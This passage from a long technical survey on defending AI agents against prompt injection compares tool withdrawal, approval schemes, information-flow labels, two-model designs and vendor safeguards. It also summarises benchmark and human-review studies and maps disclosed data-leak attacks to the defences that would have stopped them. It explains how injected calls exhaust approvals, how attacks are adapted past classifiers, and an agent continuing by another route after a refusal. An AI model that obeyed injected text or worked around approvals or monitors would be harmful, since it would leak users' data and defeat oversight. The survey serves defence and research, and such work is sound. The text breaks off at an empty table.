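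Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose an agent's job is to tell callers whether a number they guess matches a secret four-digit code. For any two codes, an attacker who guesses one of them can tell which is real, so every pair is already in $L(\text{reference agent})$. An injection that makes the agent send the whole code therefore adds no new pair, and the agent passes. Yet a caller making one honest guess has only a one in 10,000 chance of finding the code. A stricter version of the definition, in which the reference attacker must choose a guess without knowing the codes, rejects this agent.

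### When to withdraw a tool

A plan can also include a step that removes a tool for the rest of the run. In Dongol's examples, the agent has a tool for sending messages, reads an attacker's email, and at some point reads a secret.

| Tool withdrawn | What an injection can still send |
|---|---|
| After the agent has read the email and the secret | The secret |
| After the email but before the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
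| Before the email | Nothing |

The middle row shows the easiest mistake to make. A developer who thinks only about the secret would withdraw the tool just before the agent reads that secret. But the agent may already have other private data from an earlier session, and the model can act on the email as soon as it reads it.

The *fence theorem* turns this into a general rule. It applies when these conditions hold:

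- the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted text;
- nothing that happens later restores any of those tools;
- each injected instruction leads to a single tool call, and the model obeys on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers;
- the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.

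Any plan is then relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes and however the model interprets it. If the agent runs forever, the guarantee also requires the model to eventually stop following injected instructions. The theorem also holds under the stricter definition, so the guessing problem doesn't arise.

The rule closely resembles FIDES's trusted-context policy and also blocks some legitimate work, such as replying to an email after reading it. An agent that handles one request after another needs its tools back, but restoring them while the old email is still in the conversation lets instructions in that email trigger tool calls later. The program can safely restore them only in a fresh session, after clearing everything the model retained from untrusted text.

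Marking untrusted text can be proved secure only if the proof assumes that the model respects the marks. Otherwise, Dongol assumes the attacker can choose how the model interprets them.

### What a pass leaves out

A monitor that refuses every tool call passes automatically. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so neither agent can use its tools, and the real agent leaks nothing more than the reference agent does. Developers therefore have to measure utility separately.

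Removing a tool can even turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the plan deliberately sends a secret to an outsider, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same secret by fetching a web address. The agent passes because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the developer removes the sending tool, the reference agent can no longer reveal the secret. The fetch then counts as an extra leak and the agent fails, even though the outsider learns no more than before. A pass or a failure therefore shows how the agent compares with one particular plan and monitor, not how much private data gets out.

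Dongol covers only leaks. An injection that deletes the user's files or changes a password without revealing anything doesn't count against an agent, though *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* makes a similar comparison that covers such actions. Dongol also leaves out multi-agent systems, side channels, malicious tool descriptions, mistakes in the plan itself, and tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

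The largest excluded group is probably agents whose model chooses each call as it goes. They have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. Most of the products in the published attacks appear to work this way.

The proof also requires the software around the model to send every tool call through the monitor and to show the user answers without causing any effect that the attacker can see. Dongol gives the example of loading an image, which is how data left Microsoft 365 Copilot in EchoLeak.

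### Approving a tool and approving a call

An agent that must act after reading untrusted text needs to keep some of its tools. The usual alternative to withdrawing them all is to ask a person before each consequential action, and how much this helps depends heavily on exactly what the person approves.

In Dongol's example, an agent repeatedly reads an email and sends a reply that Alice has approved. Its memory also holds private data that the plan never sends. Suppose her approval applies to the sending tool, so it permits the next message whatever it contains. An attacker sends an email requesting the private data. After Alice approves her reply but before the plan sends it, the model tries to send the data. The monitor allows this message because there is a valid approval. The message uses up that approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's own reply.

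If Alice instead approves the exact call, including the full text, the monitor allows an injected call only if it is identical to the one she approved. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing extra, provided the model doesn't obey the injection forever. An attacker who can also time the messages may still learn whether the private data equals the approved reply, because the reply then leaves one step early. This leak is negligible for most purposes.

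Dongol treats Alice's approved reply as trusted, as if she had written it. In a real product, the model usually drafts the reply after reading the stranger's email, and Alice clicks a button to approve it. Approving the exact call guarantees that the agent sends what she approved, but she may not have noticed what was in it.

Software outside the model also has to enforce the approval. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

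### Tying approval to the exact bytes

Coding agents complicate approval because they often write a script to a file and then run it. If the agent can change the file after somebody approves it, the script that runs may not be the one that person approved.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by dividing the work among four roles. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person, and treats silence as a refusal. An executor runs the approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. When the gate approves a file, it computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the file's exact bytes. The executor computes the digest again before running the file and stops if the two digests differ. Each approval can be used only once.

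Jing added both protections after tests showed they were missing. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file. In a live test, two of seven attempts to swap the file after approval deleted a decoy. After the repair, none of the seven ran. An early version also let an agent reuse an approval.

The main test used 117 attacks that disguised a forbidden command, for example by writing a file path in an unusual form. With no controls, 98.3% of the attacks succeeded. The complete system, running inside an operating-system sandbox that restricts which files a program can change, reduced this to 7.7%. It also wrongly refused six of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%) because the sandbox allowed changes in fewer places than the gate did.

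A gate that checked the text of commands cut the rate from 98.3% to 43.6%, further controls cut it to 30.8%, and the sandbox cut it to 7.7%. The digest contributed nothing to this fall. It deals with files that change after approval, and in a separate set of 31 attacks on the approval process, it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

These attacks begin after the agent has decided to do something harmful, so the rates aren't comparable with AgentDojo's. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. That rate is almost the same, but the successful attacks weren't the ones the simulation had predicted.

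No people took part. Whenever the gate would have asked for approval, Jing counted the action as approved and carried out. A careful reviewer could therefore only have lowered the 7.7%. Several studies from 2026 have measured how careful reviewers are.

### When the exact call looks harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which approving the exact call doesn't help. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A note from a supplier contains an injected instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but the file contains the raw rows that the agent put there several steps earlier.

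The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays. One display contained the same facts as the full log but stated the consequence in one sentence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
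|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers who saw more information made better decisions but took about twice as long. With only 20 people per display, the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several files, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

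The software can display a consequence only if it has tracked where the data came from, much as information-flow control does. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' tracking software detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). A reviewer would have seen no warning for the other 13.

### Do people notice bad requests?

The best evidence for approval comes from Yan's study of 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task needed. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

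The extra action approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Excluding that fairly harmless call, they blocked about two thirds of the extra actions. People know what they asked for and what they would mind, but it is hard to write that into a rule beforehand.

Yan also tried letting people write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action one by one. Perhaps having set rules made them trust the requests more, but the study didn't test this.

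Results were far worse in a much larger experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

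The share of bad requests may explain some of the difference between the two results. More than a third of the requests in Yan's study were excessive, and half of those in Hossain and colleagues' were unsafe, so people had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many good ones. Real attacks are probably rarer still, which makes the lower figure a better guide to long coding sessions. However, the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing these requests with an automatic classifier.

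That classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands, and the testers had caught six of the 116 it let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, so people added almost nothing to the classifier in this experiment. They might add more if they saw only the few requests that software couldn't settle, but Anthropic didn't test that. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

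People also have trouble noticing that an agent is working against them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. With a fixed security notice, 8.6% sensed that something was wrong and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Alerts that interrupted the work raised these figures to 25.0% and 17.2%.

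The alerts helped most when checking was easy. In a task involving cover letters, the share of people who sensed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40%, but in an email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues also found that people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took them as a sign of a careful product.

### Fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are harmless, but refusals in the experiment fell as a session went on, which is hard to explain without fatigue.

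Many users avoid permission requests. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds the same habit in a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

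Developers who review code carefully can still be careless about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none. The survey can't show why, but it suggests that warning people about the risks probably won't be enough.

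Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a product treats hurried approvals as a preference, it will stop asking about actions that nobody has examined. When one participant refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, leaving the participant unsure whether it was still keeping within the limit. A refusal is reliable only if a monitor applies it to every route to the same result.

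Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the quality of the plan rather than security. But a plan comes up only once per task, and users can compare it directly with what they wanted. In designs that fix the plan before any model reads untrusted text, an attacker can't have influenced the plan the user sees. The user still can't check values the agent will find later, such as the account number on a bill, so a payment to a new account would need its own request showing where the number came from.

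## What do the defences cost, and which are in use?

Most published results for FIDES, CaMeL and Progent come from AgentDojo, where an average task takes about three and a half steps. An agent can usually predict those steps from the user's request, which helps any defence that fixes a plan or a set of permissions at the start. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks that an agent can't fully plan in advance. Most of the defences tested on it either let many attacks through or stopped the agent from doing its work.

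### Tasks with surprises

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, split equally between online shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday chores. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, and the agent has about 33 tools. In every task, the agent has to change its plan in response to something it finds, and it needs at least one helpful instruction that the user did not write. For example, a bank might hold a payment of more than $500 until the agent enters a code that the bank has emailed. Li and colleagues paired the tasks in each setting with nine or ten attacker goals, which gives 560 attack cases.

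They tested ten defences. The table shows the nine that they ran with GPT-4o, against a fixed style of attack from AgentDojo.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed, under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3 | 56.1 | 31.2 |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
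| PromptGuard 2 | Classifier | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Tool filter | Removes tools that the request doesn't seem to need | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks any departure from it | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against rules | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| CaMeL | Runs a program written at the start | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

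Without an attack, the agent completed 32 of the 60 tasks undefended, 18 with DRIFT, four with Progent and none with CaMeL. An agent that finishes nothing gives an attacker very little to hijack, so CaMeL's perfect security score here isn't evidence for its design. Among the defences that stopped nearly all attacks, DRIFT has the best balance of security and task completion. Some of the AgentDyn researchers also developed DRIFT, though they also developed PIGuard, which did badly.

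PromptGuard 2 didn't reduce the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, but under attack the agent completed only a third as many. When this classifier detects an injection, it discards the tool's entire output, including whatever the agent needed from it. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's work could therefore do so by writing text that the classifier will flag.

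### Why a fixed plan fails

In the bank example, CaMeL's planning model would write a program that reads a bill and pays it. When the bank asks for the emailed code, the program can't continue because it has no line that opens the mailbox. The planning model could have written a branch for this, but it would have had to foresee each obstacle. In some AgentDyn tasks it can't plan the steps in advance, because the user only asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email.

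The other strict defences fail on the same kind of step for different reasons. A tool filter may have removed the mail tools, since a request to pay a bill doesn't mention email. A classifier may flag the bank's message as an attack because the message is an instruction inside a tool result. Progent can add permissions as the agent works, but Li and colleagues found that it often chose the wrong ones when there were many tools. Over a long task, these mistakes built up until Progent had blocked nearly every useful tool.

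The tenth defence was Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta trained to ignore injected instructions. It completed 55.0% of tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9.0% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that such training may be the more practical strategy. But attacks on the same model succeeded only 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, so its resistance weakened on unfamiliar tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the model, 96% succeeded.

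Li and colleagues told every agent in the AgentDyn test to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, because agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. The results therefore show how the defences affect task completion when no user is available to help. In its safest mode, Progent relies on a person to approve new permissions, and COBRA asks the user for missing values. Approval might have let agents using Progent complete more tasks, but it would not have helped those using CaMeL, because the user cannot approve opening the mailbox if the program never tries to open it.

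The other choice was to concentrate on older models, since developers have probably trained newer ones on this well-known attack. Li and colleagues also tested newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the undefended agent completed 71.7% of tasks and its attack success rate was only 0.9%. Progent reduced that rate to 0.2%, but the agent then completed only 16.7% of tasks. With CaMeL, it still completed none. A better model doesn't reliably help a defended agent complete more tasks. With DRIFT, the agent completed 30.0% of tasks using GPT-4o but only 1.7% using GPT-5.1.

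On these figures, a company using Sonnet 4.5 would lose most of the agent's usefulness to prevent fewer than one successful attack per hundred attempts. But that comparison uses a weak attack. When Li and colleagues tailored attacks to AgentDyn's scenarios, the success rate against the undefended Sonnet 4.5 agent rose to 3.0%, and they expect that stronger attacks are possible.

Some later defences have done better on AgentDyn. ROPE, which checks where sensitive values come from, reduced utility by only ten percentage points. *AgentWatcher* (2026) reports that an agent using its monitor, which looks for injections using explicit rules, completed 48.3% of tasks while no attacks succeeded. Both figures come from the defences' own developers. AgentWatcher's result also comes from the fixed attack, so it shows little about how well the monitor would detect attacks written to avoid it.

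### How many tasks need a new plan?

Every task in AgentDyn forces an agent to replan, while few in AgentDojo do. How few depends on the definition. Li and colleagues count 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing dynamic planning. In their test of FIDES, Costa and colleagues reported percentages of data-dependent tasks that work out to about seven of the 16 banking tasks, nine of the 21 Slack tasks and two of the 40 office tasks. A few more from the travel setting would bring the total to about 20.

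Li and colleagues call a task static if the agent can list its tool calls from the request alone. A request to pay the bill in a named file is static, because the agent will read the file and then send money whatever the file contains. Costa and colleagues instead ask whether the data determines which action is right. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change a password if a suspicious transaction has arrived. A program can include both outcomes in advance, so the task need not involve replanning, but the data still determines whether the password should change.

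The smaller of the two counts is the better predictor of trouble for CaMeL, which can handle a choice if its planning model has planned for it. FIDES has a stricter policy that blocks a consequential action once untrusted data has influenced the decision to take it, so the larger count matters more for FIDES.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a third classification, based on how much the user leaves open. The request may specify everything ("change my address to" a given street), specify the action but leave a detail such as the payee to a document, or leave the action itself to a document, as when the user asks for everything on a to-do list to be done. Requests that leave the action open are the hardest to plan for, and in this test they were also the easiest to attack. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9%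 and 43.3% for the other two groups.

None of these counts measures the share of real office work that requires replanning. An agent that files the same report every month may never need to replan, and AgentDyn's results would then overstate how much a fixed plan limits it. An agent that handles a general inbox would probably need to replan many times a day.

### An adapted attack on Progent

Progent's developers tried attacking the model that writes its rules and found that few attacks succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times.

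| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, mean (%) | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Banking (%) | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack (%) | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Office workspace (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tasks completed under attack, mean (%) | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

Progent cut the attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adapted attack didn't raise it again. But the share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task. With Progent, the agent completed as many banking tasks as without it, but only about half as many tasks in the other two settings.

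The attack designed to beat Progent did worse than an ordinary one, which suggests that the new attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the request to get it past the model that writes the rules may also have made it less persuasive to the agent. They used only one hand-written form of the attack and did not try one that stays within the permitted actions. The office setting added nothing to the comparison, because no attack there worked on the small model even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle as Progent.

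*RAISED* (2026), which describes a way of training models to resist injection, reports a similar result. The researchers tried an automated attack that improves by learning from its successes, but in most cases it had none, so it never improved. They left those runs out of their claims because a failed attack run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness."

### Stronger tests

AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues published the same month, is a harder test. It covers ten defences and uses a leading model to revise attacks against a particular agent and its defence. Revising the attacks raised their success rate most against classifiers. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, no fixed attack got past PIGuard, but 28.0% of the revised ones did. For DataFilter, another filter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

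The defences that restrict actions resisted the revised attacks better. Against Progent, the revised attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, no more often than the fixed attack, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The success rate against DRIFT rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, perhaps because DRIFT relies on a language model to judge whether an instruction fits the task. Ma and colleagues rate CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models they tested.

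Progent lost at most seven percentage points of utility on AgentDojo's tasks here, compared with 18 in the small-model test and 47 on AgentDyn with GPT-4o. The number of tools and the quality of the model that writes the rules probably explain much of the difference. DRIFT lost more utility than Progent on AgentDojo (25 points with Claude Haiku 4.5), but much less on AgentDyn.

For requests that leave the action to a document, PIGuard let through 54.2% of the revised attacks, while Progent, DRIFT and ROPE let through at most 11% in any group of tasks. This is partly because Progent and DRIFT often allowed only tools that read data when the request named no action. That restriction stops the attacker, but also keeps the agent from doing anything on the user's list that requires a change.

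AutoDojo makes it more likely that Progent's low rates are real, but doesn't prove it. Its simulated attacker isn't told which defence is in place and has only six rounds of revision, whereas in the usual threat model the attacker has full knowledge of the system. ROPE's developers were also among AutoDojo's researchers.

Two other studies support the finding that fixed tests overstate the strength of defences that depend on recognising an attack. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which used a small model as the agent, the average of each defence's worst result rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used harmless actions as the attacker's goals and found that every model they tested became less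 resistant as the attacking model became more capable.

### What Google built into Chrome

Chrome can let Google's Gemini model click and type on websites for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several layers of protection. The model that chooses each action reads the page, so an injection can reach it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page's text. After repeated vetoes, the agent can hand control back to the user.

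Parker names the two-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations, but Chrome reverses their arrangement by letting the model that reads the page choose the actions, while an isolated critic model only approves or rejects them. This lets the agent respond to surprises, which CaMeL couldn't do on AgentDyn, but it also makes safety depend on the critic's judgement. The critic should easily recognise that opening the user's bank account is unrelated to buying a T-shirt, but a wrong account number in a payment the user requested would be harder to detect.

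The second layer limits which websites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function that isn't exposed to untrusted content determines which sites are relevant. Google's design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first release had only the second list. Chrome also blocks model-written web addresses unless they are known public ones, which makes it harder to leak data through an address, the method used in EchoLeak.

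Chrome asks the user to confirm some steps. Before the agent visits a banking or medical site, ordinary software checks the address against a list and requires approval. The agent also needs approval to sign in with a saved password, which it never sees. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a payment or a message. Some of these checks rely on models, which may miss a click that has consequences. A classifier also scans each page for injections while the agent works.

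Google described much the same protections for companies in August 2026. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, adds that an agent can't open data the employee isn't allowed to open, and that companies can apply their data-leak rules to agents. The first measure, a delegated permission, doesn't stop a hostile page from using the employee's access. The limits on sites therefore matter because they reduce that access for each task. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the layers work together.

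Under the same-origin policy, browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data. An agent can undermine this by reading a private page on one site and typing its contents into another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper, demonstrates this kind of data theft in the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. It also reports the conditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, though an attacker would first need a prompt injection that works on the model.

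### Microsoft's labels are optional

Microsoft has released FIDES, an information-flow control system, in its Agent Framework, but developers have to switch it on. FIDES can block a call that breaks a policy or request approval for it. Microsoft acknowledges that in the first version the approval request doesn't show all the label information behind it, and that the quarantined model can answer only one question at a time.

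Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a command window. This feature is experimental too, and users have to turn it on in a setting. It keeps a single label for the whole conversation, and so far it enforces policies only for some of the tools from GitHub's own MCP server. If a developer connected a mail server to the same agent, the labels would give no protection when the agent sent an email.

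Neither announcement extends these features to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacked. Microsoft presents the features as prototypes for others to try. It hopes to agree on a common label format with the developers of MCP, which would reduce the work of labelling each tool by hand.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic relies more on probes and classifiers that monitor its agents, though Claude for Chrome also asks the user to approve each task by default. Probes and classifiers reduce utility less than a fixed plan does, because they let an agent respond to whatever it finds and intervene only when something looks wrong. They also share the weakness that AutoDojo exposed in other classifiers, although Anthropic's are newer and AutoDojo did not test them.

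In its published advice, OpenAI recommends that companies give agents short-lived credentials for a single task and resource, and check each action separately at the system it would affect. In its example, a coding agent may run tests and open a draft change but may not merge it. If text in the repository tells the agent to disable a security test, the agent may propose the change, but the repository's own rules stop it from reaching the live product.

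The guide also recommends that companies work out the most serious action an agent could complete before anyone else has to make a decision. This is useful because a company can do it without estimating how often its model will be fooled. But the guide is written for customers, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI's own agents enforce.

### Meta's rule and what it gives up

Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three risky properties, so the developer must choose which drawback to accept. Meta illustrates the choices with three imaginary agents.

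- A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it must ask the user to confirm every booking or payment.
- A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms, so it works in a browser without the user's logins.
- An internal coding agent can see and change live systems, so it may read only material from approved writers.

An agent may also switch arrangements during a session. It could browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires a person's approval "or another reliable means of validation".

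That last phrase leaves the developer to judge what counts as reliable validation. Meta published the rule in October 2025, and its own support assistant, which strangers used to take over Instagram accounts the next spring, appears to have had all three properties. Meta presumably regarded its faulty comparison of email addresses as reliable validation. The rule helps a developer find where a check is essential, but somebody still has to test that the check works.

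Meta also says the rule doesn't cover less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer. In the announcement, Meta uses hypothetical examples and doesn't say which of its products follow the rule.

### Government guidance

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from several countries, including the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026; post reprinted by New Business). It treats prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models. In its summary, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, use them only for low-risk tasks, strictly limit their privileges, monitor them continuously and maintain human oversight.

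The NCSC's own advice that month was similar. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC tells organisations to start small, consider how someone could manipulate the system, watch for unusual behaviour and prepare for agents that fail or escape control. It thinks agents are likely to be most useful for repetitive, well-understood, low-risk work. A fixed plan also reduces an agent's usefulness least on such work, so an organisation that followed the advice could use the stricter defences without losing much.

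Many companies already go further than the guidance recommends. Chrome's agent can prepare purchases, and coding agents run commands on developers' computers, which few security specialists would call low-risk. NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) describes the document as practical guidance with recommendations, and companies break no rule by ignoring it.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. OpenAI's guide cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and NIST's summary of the views it collected on agent security. Neither is a binding standard. NIST doesn't regulate private companies, so even a finished standard would be voluntary for them unless a law or contract required it.

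Companies do have duties under more general laws, such as reporting data breaches. Breach laws apply after the harm has happened, and they don't specify whether a company should give its agent a fixed plan, a critic or a person to ask.

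## Which published attacks would each design have stopped?

A design would have stopped a published attack if its rules would have blocked the harmful step that the attack depended on. Task permissions block that step if it went beyond what the task needed. Information-flow control blocks it if it sent data to a reader or an action that the data's label forbids. A two-model design blocks it if the attack worked only because the model choosing the actions had read the outsider's text.

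The table applies these tests to twelve disclosed cases. "Stopped" means the design would have prevented the demonstrated harm under the stated condition, and "limited" means it would have prevented part of it. Each column is for a strict version of the design. Trusted software sets the permissions before the agent reads anything from outside, and information-flow control enforces both of FIDES's policies. The two-model column leaves out data tags because they are a form of information-flow control.

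Only one of the 36 verdicts comes from a published result about the attack itself. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs disclosed an attack through GitHub's MCP server that exposed private repositories. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* models this attack. In the model, a fence, which withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted text, blocks it. The other 35 are inferences from the designs' published rules.

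| Case | Task permissions | Information-flow control | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Limited: the agent reaches only the files the question needs | Stopped, if the displayed answer counts as an outward channel | Not stopped, if one quarantined model reads the email and internal files together |
| SearchLeak | Not stopped: the attacker's link sets the task | Limited: the request looks trusted, so only a check on who receives the results could help | Not stopped: the link's text counts as the user's request |
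| ShadowLeak | Limited: the agent reaches fewer emails, but research needs the open web | Stopped, if web requests count as sending data | Stopped, if the plan takes no web addresses from emails |
| ShareLeak | Stopped, if the permission names the email recipients in advance | Stopped, if company data has correct reader labels | Limited: the form's text can't add an email but can alter a planned one |
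| Agentforce | Stopped, on the same condition as ShareLeak | Stopped, on the same condition as ShareLeak | Limited, as for ShareLeak |
| Azure DevOps | Stopped, if the permission covers only the project under review | Stopped, if labels distinguish one project's readers from another's | Stopped, if the plan names the pages to read |
| GitHub MCP | Stopped, if the permission covers only the repository in the task | Stopped in a published model, if the fence acts no later than the first untrusted read | Stopped, if the plan names the repositories to read |
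| Claude for Chrome | Stopped, if only a real click can issue the permission | Not stopped: the task counts as the user's request | Not stopped, for the same reason |
| ChatGPT memory | Stopped, if reading a page gives no right to write to memory | Stopped, if writing to memory counts as a consequential action | Stopped, if the page's text never reaches the planning model, even from memory |
| ServiceNow | Stopped, if the second agent uses only rights that the first can pass on | Stopped, if labels travel with requests between agents | Stopped, if neither planning model reads the record's text |
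| Cline | Stopped, if the sorting agent can't reach the publishing credential | Stopped, if every command passes the check | Stopped, if the quarantined model can return only a category |
| Meta's support assistant | Stopped, if software sends links only to the registered address | Not stopped: the caller's request counts as trusted | Not stopped: the stranger is the user |

Some conditions are much easier to meet than others. Cline's developers could have kept a publishing credential away from an agent that sorts problem reports without changing how the agent worked. Labelling every document in a large company with the people allowed to read it would take far more work.

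In the SearchLeak, Claude for Chrome and Meta cases, the attacker's request arrived through the input meant for the user's. Labels and separate models both treat that input as the user's request, so they can't detect that somebody else wrote it. A permission check can detect this in the Claude for Chrome and Meta cases by verifying the click or the caller, but not in SearchLeak, where a logged-in employee clicked the link.

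### What happened when researchers rebuilt the attacks

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as 108 offline tests. Nearly every test had a control that left out the suspected cause. They ran the tests on five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

Twelve of the tests recreated prompt injection attacks on real products, including EchoLeak and the GitHub attack. They caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions, although the hostile text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. Neither EchoLeak nor the GitHub attack worked on any model tested, even after the researchers tried older models and checked their setup for faults. However, the older GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of its ten sessions on each of five other rebuilt attacks, including the one on ServiceNow, and never in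 the controls.

Tests can't show that a defence works if the attack already fails without it, so these tests can't confirm the table's entry for EchoLeak. Wang and colleagues also ran 62 of the 108 tests with defences taken from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. They then adapted 25 of those tests to the defence in place. The next table gives their combined results for the five models.

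| Kind of defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
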